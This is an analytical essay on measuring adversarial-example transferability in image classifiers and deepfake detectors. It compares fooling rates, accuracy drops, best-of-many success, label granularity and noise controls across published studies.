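The conditional success rate measures how often an attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. That suits *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, because its 60 detectors varied a good deal in how well they recognised fakes, and many had been trained on only one kind of manipulation.

Leaving out the target's clean errors means that different targets are scored on different images. A target with 95% clean accuracy is scored on nearly the whole test set, while one with 60% is scored only on the images that are easier for it, which may also be the ones on which it is hardest to fool. Two conditional success rates can therefore differ because the images differ. If the targets share a dataset, they can all be scored on the images that every target classified correctly before the attack, though this leaves fewer and easier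 images. This doesn't work for comparing a bird classifier with a car classifier, because they don't share a dataset.

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) also exclude images that the source model mislabels, keeping only those that both models label correctly before the attack. They then divide the number that fool the target by the number that fool the source. They reason that the raw number of transferred images rises with both models' accuracy, because a more accurate source provides more correctly labelled images to attack, and a more accurate target has more correct labels that an attack can change.

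Changing the denominator can reverse a comparison. In one of their experiments, the source and target were copies of a small network, VGG-11, trained from different random starting points. Of 10,000 test images, more transferred on CIFAR-10 (an average of 4,123) than on CIFAR-100 (2,982), but as a share of the images that had fooled the source, fewer transferred on CIFAR-10 (58.6%) than on CIFAR-100 (66.4%).

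Ravikumar and colleagues could remove images that either model misclassified because source and target had the same labels in each test. When label spaces differ, this screening works only for the target. With bird photographs, the experimenter can use species labels to remove images that the target misclassified before the attack, but not those that an ImageNet source misclassified.

### One attack under two measures

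Two papers can report the same attack on the same tasks with numbers that look unrelated. Zhang and colleagues ran CDA on the four coarse-grained tasks with VGG-19 as the source. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* introduces the dSVA attack and compares it with CDA, using the same source and following Zhang and colleagues' settings. The three middle columns of the next table come from Zhang and colleagues' accuracies.

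| Target | Accuracy after attack (Zhang and colleagues) | Error rate after attack | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | "Transferability" in the dSVA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.60% | 18.40% | 12.18 | 12.99% | 12.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.53% | 48.47% | 22.74 | 30.62% | 30.79% |
| SVHN | 92.64% | 7.36% | 3.39 | 3.53% | 3.36% |
| STL-10 | 71.43% | 28.57% | 6.16 | 7.94% | 7.56% |

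A low number means a strong attack in the first column of results but a weak one in the last. The last column's exact definition is harder to find. The dSVA paper defines its main measure, the fooling rate, as the share of all generated adversarial examples that fool the target. It gives no formula for the cross-domain results, which it labels only "transferability (%)".

The STL-10 result shows that the definition does not cover every perturbed image that the target mislabels, although its literal wording could include even those mislabelled before the attack. The STL-10 classifier gets 22.41% of clean images wrong, so an error rate of 7.56% on perturbed images would mean that the attack had made it far more accurate.

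The column is also unlikely to be a count of changed labels. Zhang and colleagues found an accuracy drop of 6.16 points on STL-10, so a changed-label rate of 7.56% would leave at most 1.4 points for changes among images that were already wrong. That would mean at most about 6% of the wrong answers changed, compared with at least 7.9% of the right ones. Wrong answers usually change more easily, so their rate should be higher.

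The relative drop fits best, as all four figures are within 0.4 points of it. A conditional success rate would fit almost as well if the attack corrected very few mistakes. Small differences are expected because the dSVA comparison used newly trained generators, with 32 images per training step instead of Zhang and colleagues' 16.

So once both papers' results are on the same scale, they agree for CDA made on VGG-19 but not for CDA made on ResNet-152. For ResNet-152, Zhang and colleagues' accuracies imply relative drops of 29.1% on CIFAR-10 and 47.1% on CIFAR-100, while the dSVA paper reports 10.34% and 28.23%. The choice of denominator doesn't explain a gap this large, since the same scale brings the VGG-19 results into agreement. The retraining may be responsible, but Zhang and colleagues found far less variation when they retrained their own attack, and neither paper measures the variation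 from retraining CDA.

### The best of several tries

The attack in *NAT* adds another complication because it can make many perturbed versions of each image. It trains a separate generator for each of 40 channels in one layer of VGG-16. Each channel responds to a different visual pattern, so the generators produce different textures. Average accuracy on the nine fine-grained targets was 40.94% with only the top-ranked generator, 17.97% with ten generators, and 12.38% with all forty.

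With ten tries, the attack succeeds on an image if the target mislabels at least one of the ten perturbed versions, so 17.97% is the share of images that the target labelled correctly in all ten. Accuracy after a single try estimates how often the target labels a perturbed image correctly. When accuracy is measured over a set of tries, it can only fall or stay the same as the set grows, even if every new perturbation is weaker than the last, so the later figures don't mean that the perturbations became stronger.

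Weak perturbations can look strong on this measure. Suppose each version makes 5% of a perfect target's answers wrong, and the failures are independent. Accuracy is then 95% after one try, 60% after ten and 13% after forty. *NAT* reports about the same accuracy after forty tries, although each of its generators is much stronger on its own than the perturbations in this example.

If ten generators were each as effective as the first and failed independently, accuracy would have been below 1% even on the most resistant of the nine targets. The actual average of 17.97% and the small gain from thirty further tries suggest that an image that resists one perturbation tends to resist others.

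Repeated tries also make lucky guesses less of a protection, because a model that guessed afresh each time would almost never be right on every try. With forty tries, accuracy on the ResNet-50 aircraft model was 0.54%, below the 1% that random guessing among 100 types of aircraft would achieve on a single image.

The best-of-forty result is the right measure if one success is enough and failures have no consequences, as when someone uploads forty copies of a banned picture and needs only one to get through. An attacker with a single chance would have to know in advance which version would work. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't query the target, so their 50.93% in the *NAT* tests should be compared with the single-try figure of 40.94%. To compare ten tries fairly, one would have to give the older attack ten different generators too.

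Even the single-try figure involves some selection, because the attacker ranks the generators by how well they fool another ImageNet model (DenseNet-121 in the main experiments). Ranking them with ResNet-152 instead changed the forty-try average to 9.5%, and using VGG-16 changed it to 14.6%. The attacker has to fix the order of the generators without looking at the target's results, or the single-try figure could actually be the best of forty tries.

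A best-of-many success rate can be much higher than an average one. Across the 60 deepfake detectors, perturbations made on one detector and tried on another succeeded on average 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with the other method. When the study took the strongest perturbation for each image from all 59 other detectors and both methods, the average success rate was 96.37%. It fell to 64.48% when the study excluded every source that shared the target's architecture or had trained on all of its manipulated images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* describes both best-of-many rates as upper bounds, not as what an attacker should expect without feedback from the target.

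Both kinds of score are useful. The high figures show that nearly every image has some perturbation in the pool that works, so these detectors are not as safe from transferred attacks as the low averages alone would suggest. The averages show that an attacker who picks a source model blindly will not usually succeed. SecML-Torch, a software library for testing models against attacks, has a *secmlt.metrics package* with separate functions for the success rate of a single attack and the "worst-case success rate of multiple attack runs".

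## How the target's list of classes affects the count

Zhang and colleagues' VGG-16 attack lowered accuracy much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and random guessing explained little of the gap. Another likely cause is that CIFAR-100 has narrower classes, such as separate ones for pine and oak trees. A perturbation that makes a pine look slightly more like an oak can change the label if the target model has both classes, but not if it has a single class for trees.

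A classifier divides the space of images into regions by class. Adding classes adds boundaries between regions, so images tend to lie closer to a boundary, and a perturbation of a given size typically pushes more of them across one.

### Merging narrow classes

There is one case where the direction of the effect is certain. Suppose the broad labels come from merging the narrow labels of a single target model. Let g be the rule that replaces each narrow label with its broad one, so that g(beagle) = g(pug) = dog. The broad label changes under attack when

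g(f_t(x')) ≠ g(f_t(x)).

If the broad label changes, the narrow label must have changed too, because g would map identical narrow labels f_t(x) and f_t(x') to the same broad label. So every image that counts towards the broad fooling rate also counts towards the narrow one. But a change from beagle to pug counts only towards the narrow rate. Merging classes can therefore lower the fooling rate or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

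Suppose an attack changes the predicted breed on 40 of 100 dog photographs, and 34 of those 40 are labeled as another breed. The fooling rate is 40% if each breed is a separate class and 6% if every breed counts as "dog".

Similarly, merging classes can't lower accuracy on a fixed set of images, as long as the true labels are merged in the same way. The accuracy drop can grow or shrink, because merging also raises clean accuracy. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) report examples of both in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They attacked CIFAR-100 classifiers directly with a budget of 8 and scored the answers once with the 100 classes and once with the dataset's 20 broad groups. The second classifier below combines one network that picks the group with twenty that pick the class within it, all trained to resist attacks. The drops are calculated from the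 published accuracies.

| Classifier | Labels | Clean accuracy | After attack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100 | 73.21% | 0.01% | 73.2 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 20 | 82.57% | 24.89% | 57.7 |
| Combined networks | 100 | 46.62% | 22.00% | 24.6 |
| Combined networks | 20 | 62.49% | 32.86% | 29.6 |

Merging classes made the attack on the combined networks look stronger. Some mistakes on clean images became correct answers, which raised clean accuracy by about 16 points, and the attack could then make some of those answers wrong again. Merging can also raise or lower the conditional success rate, because it changes which images count as correct before the attack.

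### Targets trained separately

The proof applies only to a single model whose answers are relabelled afterwards. If one model is trained to recognise dog breeds and another only "dog" and "cat", their decision boundaries will be in different places. An image could lie well inside "beagle" on the first model but close to the boundary with "cat" on the second. The proof therefore doesn't establish which of two separately trained models will have the higher fooling rate.

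Experiments suggest that models with more classes are usually easier to fool. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained networks on growing sets of classes from three small datasets and attacked only images each network had classified correctly. Robustness fell as the number of classes grew, with some random variation. Each new class also added training images, but *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found the same trend for handwritten digits when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. Both experiments added new kinds of image instead of splitting existing classes into finer ones, so the test images changed along with the labels.

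The similarity of the classes matters as well as their number. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) chose three sets of 50 classes from the CUB birds, one with similar species, one with dissimilar species and one at random. It fine-tuned the same network on each and used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that will alter its predicted label. That change averaged 0.95% of the image's overall magnitude for the similar species, 1.59% for the random set and 2.16% for the dissimilar species. With DeepFool limited to five steps, accuracy after attack was 1.07%, 3.74% and 6.94%, in the same order. The accuracies are weaker evidence than the distances, because networks are also less accurate on similar species before any attack.

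Those were all direct attacks. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested transfer between networks with different class lists, using the same task, training data and architecture for source and target. Their networks detect whether someone has edited a photograph. Zhao and Stamm edited image patches with added noise, blurring or median filtering, at five settings each, and trained each of six architectures with three class lists:

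- two classes, "unaltered" and "manipulated"
- four classes, "unaltered" and one for each kind of edit
- sixteen classes, "unaltered" and one for each edit at each setting

They then attacked 6,000 edited patches to get them labeled "unaltered". Since all three class lists contain that label, success means the same thing on every target. One attack, which adjusts each image in 100 small steps, succeeded on 87% to 98% of patches, depending on the class list, when tested on the network used to create the attacked images. It succeeded on none of the patches when tested on networks with a different class list, in all 36 combinations.

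The other attack, which trains a generator to imitate unaltered images, transferred a little. The table gives averages over the six architectures. The transfer score is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source.

| Classes in source | Success on source | Classes in target | Success on target | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 4 | 12.2% | 0.139 |
| 2 | 79% | 16 | 4.5% | 0.057 |
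| 4 | 93% | 2 | 11.1% | 0.115 |
| 4 | 93% | 16 | 5.9% | 0.060 |
| 16 | 91% | 2 | 25.9% | 0.290 |
| 16 | 91% | 4 | 21.4% | 0.240 |

Individual transfer scores vary widely around these averages, from 0 to 0.588. Still, the results clearly show the limits of the merging proof. If the two-class network were the sixteen-class network with its fifteen kinds of edit merged, both would label the same patches "unaltered", and the transfer score would be 1.

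Zhao and Stamm attribute the failure to the class definitions, which they describe as the only difference between the networks. But they trained every network from scratch and report no control in which a network was retrained with the same class list. Retraining alone can reduce transfer considerably, as it did between Ravikumar and colleagues' two copies of VGG-11. The forensic experiment therefore measures the combined effect of a new class list and a new training run. It may also be an unusually hard case for transfer, because added noise is one of the edits these networks learn to detect, and an adversarial perturbation can look like added noise.

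### Where the changed labels land

How much merging classes would lower a fooling rate depends on how often the new label is close to the old one. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues measured this for transferred attacks in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021). They used two standard methods to attack 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, and collected 289,244 cases in which an image made on one network fooled another.

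In 71.1% of these cases, the new label was already among the target's top five predictions for the clean photograph, and in 59.6% it was among the top three. The original label ranked first, so a wrong label picked at random would fill one of the other four places in the top five 0.4% of the time.

Ozbulak and colleagues also used the ImageNet class hierarchy to measure how often an image stayed within a broader collection of classes. The next table pairs collections of living things with collections of objects that have about as many classes. The last column is the share expected if the target's wrong labels were random.

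| Collection | Classes | Stayed in the collection | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% |
| Arthropods | 47 | 67.1% | 4.6% |
| Clothing | 49 | 38.8% | 4.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% |

Size explains little of the difference between canines and devices. Dog breeds look alike, while two devices may have little in common except their purpose. If a target merged all its canine classes into one, only 8,205 of the 53,294 successes on canine photographs would still count. The effect on the overall fooling rate would depend on how many of the test images showed canines.

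These figures probably overstate how close the new labels are for attacks in general. Ozbulak and colleagues checked the images at every step and stopped an attack once it succeeded, so many of the images may have only just crossed the nearest class boundary. But they allowed one of the two attacks a budget of 38, more than twice the usual 16, and its images were still classified as canines just as often (85.7%).

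### Measuring how severe a change is

In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri and colleagues propose three measures that account for the new label. They tested these measures with six attacks, plus a variant of one of them, on four ImageNet networks (CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152), using the 10,000 correctly classified images mentioned earlier.

The first measure, fooling rate at rank K, is the share of images whose original label is no longer among the target's top K after the attack. With K = 1, it is the ordinary fooling rate. DeepFool has a high ordinary fooling rate, but it never pushed the original label below third place on any of the 10,000 images. It almost always just swapped the top two labels, because it is designed to stop at the nearest decision boundary.

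Mopuri and colleagues summarised each attack by the area under the curve of this rate for K up to 100. DeepFool scored 0.02 on all four networks. PGD, which takes many small steps, scored between 0.68 and 0.83. An ordinary fooling rate would show little of this difference.

Fooling rates at rank K are hard to compare when targets have different numbers of classes. If an attack made a target's ranking completely random, the original label would fall outside the top five 99.5% of the time with 1,000 classes but only 50% of the time with ten.

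For semantic severity, they use Wu-Palmer similarity, which compares two labels by their positions in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. The formula is

similarity = 2 × (depth of the closest shared category) / (sum of the two labels' depths).

If two dog breeds are both 12 levels deep and share the category "hound" at level 11, their similarity is 22/24, or 0.92. If a breed at level 12 and a fire truck at level 10 have their deepest shared category at level 3, their similarity is 6/22, or 0.27. Mopuri and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the similarity between the old and new labels is below 0.7. About 95% of all pairs of ImageNet classes are below that threshold, so the rule excludes only changes between fairly closely related classes.

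By this measure, universal perturbations did more damage than most attacks tailored to each image. They tend to push many different images into the same few classes, which often have little to do with what the images show. After one universal attack on GoogLeNet, the labels predicted for 50,000 images came from only 17% of the available classes.

The visual measure compares two classes by their weights in the last layer of each network, so it doesn't need a tree of categories. Each class has a list of weights there that works roughly as its template, and the similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their lists. A change counts if this similarity is below 0.1, which again is true of about 95% of pairs.

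The semantic and visual measures can give different results. DeepFool produced a confusion between brain coral and jackfruit, which are far apart in WordNet (0.46) but have similar bumpy textures and a visual similarity of 0.23. That change counts as severe by meaning but not by appearance. The measures also rank whole networks differently. Of the four networks, ResNet-152 had the least semantic damage and the most visual damage. A claim that one model's errors are "less severe" than another's therefore needs to specify the measure and the threshold.

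### Is every changed label a failure?

Researchers have long been uneasy about counting changes between dog breeds as successes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called it "uninteresting" when an attack made a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They introduced an attack that targets the class the network gives the lowest probability, to produce mistakes such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which proposes a defence for ImageNet networks, reports only accuracy under targeted attacks for the same reason.

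The usual reply is that a robust model shouldn't change its answer at all when the image looks the same to a person. Mopuri and colleagues accept this for robustness. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, object more specifically that an attack that can force a chosen label is stronger than one that can only cause an error, but a defence that resists only attacks with a chosen label is weaker than one that resists both. A measure that ignores small changes in the label is therefore strict when used to judge attacks and lenient when used to judge defences.

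In that dispute, the choice of measure mattered less than the strength of the attack. The defence's published accuracy under targeted attack was 27.9%. Engstrom and colleagues ran a targeted attack for up to 1,000 steps instead of ten and reduced accuracy to 0.6%, while an untargeted attack reduced it to 0.1%. They tested the publicly released model, which was not the model that produced the 27.9% figure.

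The reply seems right for claims about stability. If a defence is supposed to keep predictions constant within some budget, a change from beagle to pug within that budget shows that it fails. The reply is less convincing for claims about what an attacker can achieve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Other uses may need finer distinctions than ImageNet makes, so an attacker could want to change a prediction from one species to a similar one. The severity of an error, as measured in a tree of categories, is therefore only a rough guide to its harm.

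Severity also matters when someone compares fooling rates across targets, even if the claim is only about transfer. A higher rate on a bird classifier than on a scene classifier could mean that the perturbation transfers better to the bird classifier, or just that the bird classes are closer together.

Scoring severity after an attack can make a model look safer than it is, because the attacker may not have been trying to cause a severe error. Under an ordinary untargeted attack, the standard CIFAR-100 network still put 24.89% of images in the right broad group. Ma and colleagues then targeted each of the 95 classes outside the right group, one at a time, and the attack succeeded on all 1,000 images they tested. The network therefore had no real resistance to severe errors, though the result doesn't show how often such errors would transfer, because the attack was run directly on the network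 with many tries per image.

### Targets with no common hierarchy

Severity is harder to compare when one target recognises birds and another recognises scenes or house numbers. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) notes that the same error has a different impact under a different hierarchy, and *Hier-COS* (2025) repeats an earlier criticism that severity scores are hard to compare across hierarchies. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses WordNet to treat confusing a foxhound with a fire truck as worse than confusing it with a wolfhound. WordNet could cover several targets, but someone would have to match each target's classes to its entries, and it offers no useful distance between the digits 3 and 8.

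One option is to rescale severity within each target. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) calls a mistake severe if it is more than half as bad as the worst possible mistake in that dataset's hierarchy. The threshold can also be a percentile, so that a randomly chosen wrong label would count as severe equally often on every target. A percentile threshold on the visual measure needs no hierarchy. Either method makes the scores more comparable, but not fully, because the worst mistake a bird classifier can make is still to choose another bird.

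Comparing the errors under attack with the same target's ordinary errors would probably be more informative. For the standard CIFAR-100 network, the published accuracies imply that 35% of clean errors stayed within the right broad group, compared with 25% of errors under the untargeted attack, so the attack's errors were somewhat more severe. The same comparison could be made for a bird classifier and a scene classifier, each with its own grouping. However, the two sets of errors come from different images, because a network's ordinary mistakes are concentrated on the difficult ones.

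Experimenters can also choose a task in which every error is serious. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a contest with only two classes, birds and bicycles, so no error can be dismissed as a confusion between similar classes. The contest excludes any image on which the human labellers did not all agree.

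## Noise controls and what was carried across domains

Random noise also changes labels, especially where the target's margin is narrow, so a changed label, however severe the change, doesn't show that the source model contributed to it. A noise control repeats the measurement with random noise of matched size in place of the attack, and the difference between the two results is the attack's excess over noise. Without this control, readers can't tell how much of a small effect came from the attack. Zhang and colleagues compare attacks with one another on their seven target tasks but not with noise, so noise of the same size might have produced some of the 5.59-point drop on SVHN.

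Naseer and colleagues included a noise control in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. They also ran two easily confused kinds of experiment, which differ in what crosses domains.

### Foreign images and a foreign source model

In both experiments, their perturbation generator produced an altered copy of each training image. They clipped the copy to the perturbation budget, ran the source model on both versions, and trained the generator to increase the difference between the two outputs. The source model's prediction for the original can stand in for a true label, so the training images can show anything, including things the source model has no class for. The targets were always ImageNet classifiers.

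In one experiment the source model was an ImageNet classifier, so only the generator's training images came from another domain. With VGG-16 as the source and a budget of 10, a generator trained on comics changed 99.56% of VGG-19's labels, and one trained on paintings changed 98.97%. The abstract's success rate of about 99% comes from this experiment, in which source and target share all 1,000 labels. VGG-16 and VGG-19 also have nearly the same design. On ResNet-152, the same comics generator changed only 58.18% of labels.

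The abstract lists medical images alongside paintings and cartoons as training material for these attacks, but the results with ImageNet source models cover only paintings, comics and ImageNet photographs. The highest rate for X-rays at a budget of 10, 40.81%, comes from the other experiment.

In that experiment, the source model was ChexNet, a pneumonia-detection network whose outputs match no ImageNet class. The table gives the fooling rates for noise and for generators trained on X-rays or comics. Generators trained on paintings had slightly lower fooling rates than those trained on comics throughout.

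| Budget | Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| 10 | X-ray generator | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| 10 | Comics generator | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |
| 16 | Gaussian noise | 33.80% | 25.76% | 23.30% |
| 16 | X-ray generator | 62.14% | 34.49% | 31.81% |
| 16 | Comics generator | 67.75% | 51.78% | 50.37% |
| 32 | Gaussian noise | 61.07% | 47.21% | 39.90% |
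| 32 | X-ray generator | 88.12% | 62.17% | 59.49% |
| 32 | Comics generator | 87.90% | 71.91% | 71.85% |

In the two experiments, attack success fell far more when the source model came from another domain than when the training images did. With ResNet-152 as the source, VGG-19 as the target and a budget of 10, generators trained on ImageNet photographs, comics and paintings changed 93.26%, 88.84% and 85.88% of labels. Switching from photographs to comics or paintings therefore lowered the rate by about 4 to 7 points. Keeping the comics but replacing ResNet-152 with ChexNet lowered it by another 40 points.

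The source model's design probably explains little of that loss. ChexNet is a DenseNet-121, and Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack with DenseNet-169, a network from the same family, trained on ImageNet. At a budget of 10, their attack reduced accuracy to 7.91% on VGG-19, 6.46% on ResNet-50 and 5.13% on DenseNet-121, compared with 45.78%, 59.26% and 60.40% for ChexNet and comics. Zhang and colleagues also trained their generator on ImageNet photographs instead of comics, but using images from another domain made too little difference elsewhere to explain such a gap, so the source model's training seems to matter most.

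The training images mattered more when the source was ChexNet. Comics beat X-rays by 7.7 points on VGG-19, 11.7 on ResNet-50 and 11.3 on DenseNet-121, again at a budget of 10. Naseer and colleagues point out that X-rays have little of the texture that ImageNet models rely on. Comics also have colours and patterns that X-rays lack, so the comics generator may do better partly because its training images are closer to the target's own.

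Only the X-ray generator used both images and a source model from medicine. Zhang and colleagues consider mixing domains unrealistic because an attacker may know only one. That seems too strict, since a real attacker can easily download comics. But whether domains are mixed does matter for the claim that perturbations transfer from medicine to photographs, which only the X-ray rows test directly.

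Even the X-ray rows may reflect training on ImageNet. When Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced ChexNet in 2017, they initialized it with weights from a network trained on ImageNet. If Naseer and colleagues initialized their copy the same way, it may have kept features that it shared with the target models. The label spaces would still differ, but the domain gap would be smaller than the term "chest X-ray model" suggests.

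A supplementary experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes, trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each set, and tested transfer to the unseen classes. Both sets contain ordinary photographs, so the image style stays much the same. The experiment compared two ways of training the generator. With a noise control added, it could also measure how much transfer survives when only the classes change.

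### The budget behind 88% and 72%

In their conclusion, Naseer and colleagues give success rates of about 88% and 72% for generators trained on X-rays and comics, without stating a budget. These figures match only the rows for a budget of 32. At that budget, the X-ray generator changed 88.12% of VGG-19's labels, and the comics generator changed 71.91% of ResNet-50's and 71.85% of DenseNet-121's. The conclusion lists VGG-16 instead of VGG-19. At a budget of 10, the budget used in the abstract, the same three rates are 40.81%, 33.69% and 31.81%.

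A budget of 32 lets every value change by up to an eighth of the full scale. Noise of that size changed 61.07% of VGG-19's labels without a source model. A reader who sees only the "88%" figure might credit all of it to perturbations learned from X-rays.

### Two ways to subtract noise

The plain excess is the attack's fooling rate minus the noise rate. For the X-ray generator on ResNet-50 at a budget of 10, it is 22.00 − 18.06 = 3.94 points. On VGG-19 at a budget of 32, it is 88.12 − 61.07 = 27.05 points.

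Plain excess has a ceiling, because an attack can't change more than 100% of labels. If noise already changes 61%, even a perfect attack has an excess of only 39 points. A rescaled version divides by the room that noise leaves:

(attack − noise) / (1 − noise).

This gives 3.94 / 81.94 = 4.8% for ResNet-50 and 27.05 / 38.93 = 69.5% for VGG-19.

The rescaled figure equals the attack's success rate on images that noise did not change only if the attack also changed every image that noise changed. The published totals don't show whether it did. On ResNet-50, the attack changed 4.8% of the noise-resistant images if it did, and 26.8% if the attack and the noise changed entirely different images. The rescaled figure is therefore a minimum. The overlap is probably large because images with narrow margins are vulnerable to both, but measuring it would require results for each image.

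The formula also follows from treating the attack as two independent chances to change a label, one from noise-like disruption and one from the learned pattern. It then gives the probability that the learned pattern would change a label by itself. Independence is a convenient assumption that the experiment does not establish.

The next table gives both corrections for the X-ray generator, with the plain excess in points followed by the rescaled excess.

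| Budget | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.22; 22.5% | 3.94; 4.8% | 3.48; 4.2% |
| 16 | 28.34; 42.8% | 8.73; 11.8% | 8.51; 11.1% |
| 32 | 27.05; 69.5% | 14.96; 28.3% | 19.59; 32.6% |

On VGG-19, as the budget rises from 16 to 32, the plain excess falls slightly because noise had already changed so many labels, while the rescaled excess rises from 42.8% to 69.5%. On the other two networks, both measures keep rising, so a claim about how far the attack outperforms noise means little unless it states the budget.

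Even the smallest of these differences is too large to be sampling error. With 50,000 test images, the standard error of the difference on ResNet-50 is below 0.3 points. Training the generator again could shift the result by more than that, and Naseer and colleagues don't report repeated runs for this experiment.

### Changed labels and lost accuracy

Naseer and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for these tests. Their code page, *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"*, links the project to the ImageNet networks distributed with PyTorch, which lists clean accuracies of 72.38% for VGG-19, 76.13% for ResNet-50 and 74.43% for DenseNet-121. The drops below use those figures.

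| Target and budget | Perturbation | Fooling rate | Accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 10 | Gaussian noise | 18.06% | 70.74% | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50, 10 | X-ray generator | 22.00% | 67.72% | 8.4 |
| VGG-19, 32 | Gaussian noise | 61.07% | 35.48% | 36.9 |
| VGG-19, 32 | X-ray generator | 88.12% | 10.92% | 61.5 |

On ResNet-50, the X-ray generator changed 22% of labels but lowered accuracy by only 8.4 points. The drops are approximate because clean accuracy depends on details such as how the tester crops and resizes the photographs. Zhang and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 70.95% for VGG-19 and 74.61% for ResNet-50, and using those figures would make the drops about 1.5 points smaller.

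Comparing the attack with noise avoids this uncertainty because clean accuracy cancels out. Accuracy under the X-ray generator's attack was lower than under noise by 3.02 points for ResNet-50 and 24.56 points for VGG-19. These differences are 4.3% and 69.2% of the accuracy under noise, close to the rescaled fooling rates of 4.8% and 69.5%. In these two cases, the choice between fooling rate and accuracy matters much less when noise is the baseline.

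### Whether the noise was strong enough

Two perturbations can stay within the same budget and still differ in energy, the sum of their squared changes. If every value moves by 10, the root-mean-square change is 10. Noise spread evenly between −10 and 10 has a root-mean-square change of 5.8 and a third of the energy. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, clipped to ±10, has one of 7.2 and about half the energy.

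Attacks tend to use the whole budget. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) found that a generator trained under a limit on each value perturbed each pixel by the maximum allowed. During optimisation by Mopuri and colleagues, so many values reached ±10 that they repeatedly halved the whole pattern to let it keep improving. Naseer and colleagues clip their generator's unrestricted output image to the budget, so many of its values probably sit at the limit as well.

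Naseer and colleagues don't state the variance of their Gaussian noise or whether they clipped it. Mopuri and colleagues found that evenly spread noise with a budget of 10 changed 8.40% of VGG-19's labels, whereas Naseer and colleagues' Gaussian noise changed 23.59%. The Gaussian noise may have been stronger, or the two groups may have used different copies of VGG-19 or prepared the images differently. If 8.40% were the baseline, the X-ray generator's excess on VGG-19 would be 32.41 points instead of 17.22.

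One way to see whether energy could explain the results is to ask how large the noise must be to match the attack. On ResNet-50, the X-ray generator's 22.00% at a budget of 10 falls between the noise rates for budgets of 10 and 16. Interpolating in a straight line gives the following noise budgets for attacks with a budget of 10:

| Generator | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
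| X-rays | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Comics | 25 | 22 | 24 |

If the control was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the budget, clipped at the budget, it would need a budget of about 14 to have as much energy as an attack that uses its full budget of 10. Noise with a budget of 14 would match the X-ray generator on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, so the generator's small advantage on those networks could come entirely from energy. If the noise was uniform, the matching budget would be about 17, which is still too small to explain the X-ray result on VGG-19 or any of the comics results. If Naseer and colleagues used unclipped noise with a standard deviation of 10, the energies were already about equal, so energy would not explain the small advantages.

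Comparing sizes in this way is also useful for stronger attacks. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) reports that a universal perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 2,000 to change 40% of labels, while a random vector needed 10,000. The attack was built on the same network it was tested on, and the fivefold difference is far larger than any in the ChexNet experiment.

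### What a matched control would be

When an attack changes every value by the full budget, the simplest matched control also changes every value by the full budget, but chooses up or down at random. The control then has the same largest change and the same energy as the attack. When many of the attack's changes are smaller than the budget, an experimenter can instead shuffle them among the pixels, which preserves their sizes and destroys only their pattern.

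In tests on CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal perturbation with random vectors of the same Euclidean length, 2,000. The perturbation changed 85% of labels and the random vectors changed 10%, so energy alone doesn't explain the attack's success.

They also showed that a random pattern can do much better if it points in a suitable direction. They computed the smallest adversarial change for many images, found the 100 directions that best summarised those changes, and picked a random combination of those directions. At the same length of 2,000, this pattern changed nearly 38% of labels on new images. An attack could therefore outperform independent noise by producing any pattern to which image classifiers are sensitive, even if it had learned little from its source model.

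To test what ChexNet contributed, one could train the same generator against a copy of the network with random weights, using the same images and budget. If those perturbations worked just as well, their success would come from the texture of the comics or the design of the generator rather than from ChexNet's training on X-rays. The generators on the code page can't be used for this comparison because Naseer and colleagues trained them against four ImageNet networks, not ChexNet.

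Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, reduced the influence of noise by keeping only about 500 images that all five of their networks labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence. Random changes are less likely to alter such predictions, so each success is more informative, but the results apply only to images that the target classifies with very high confidence.

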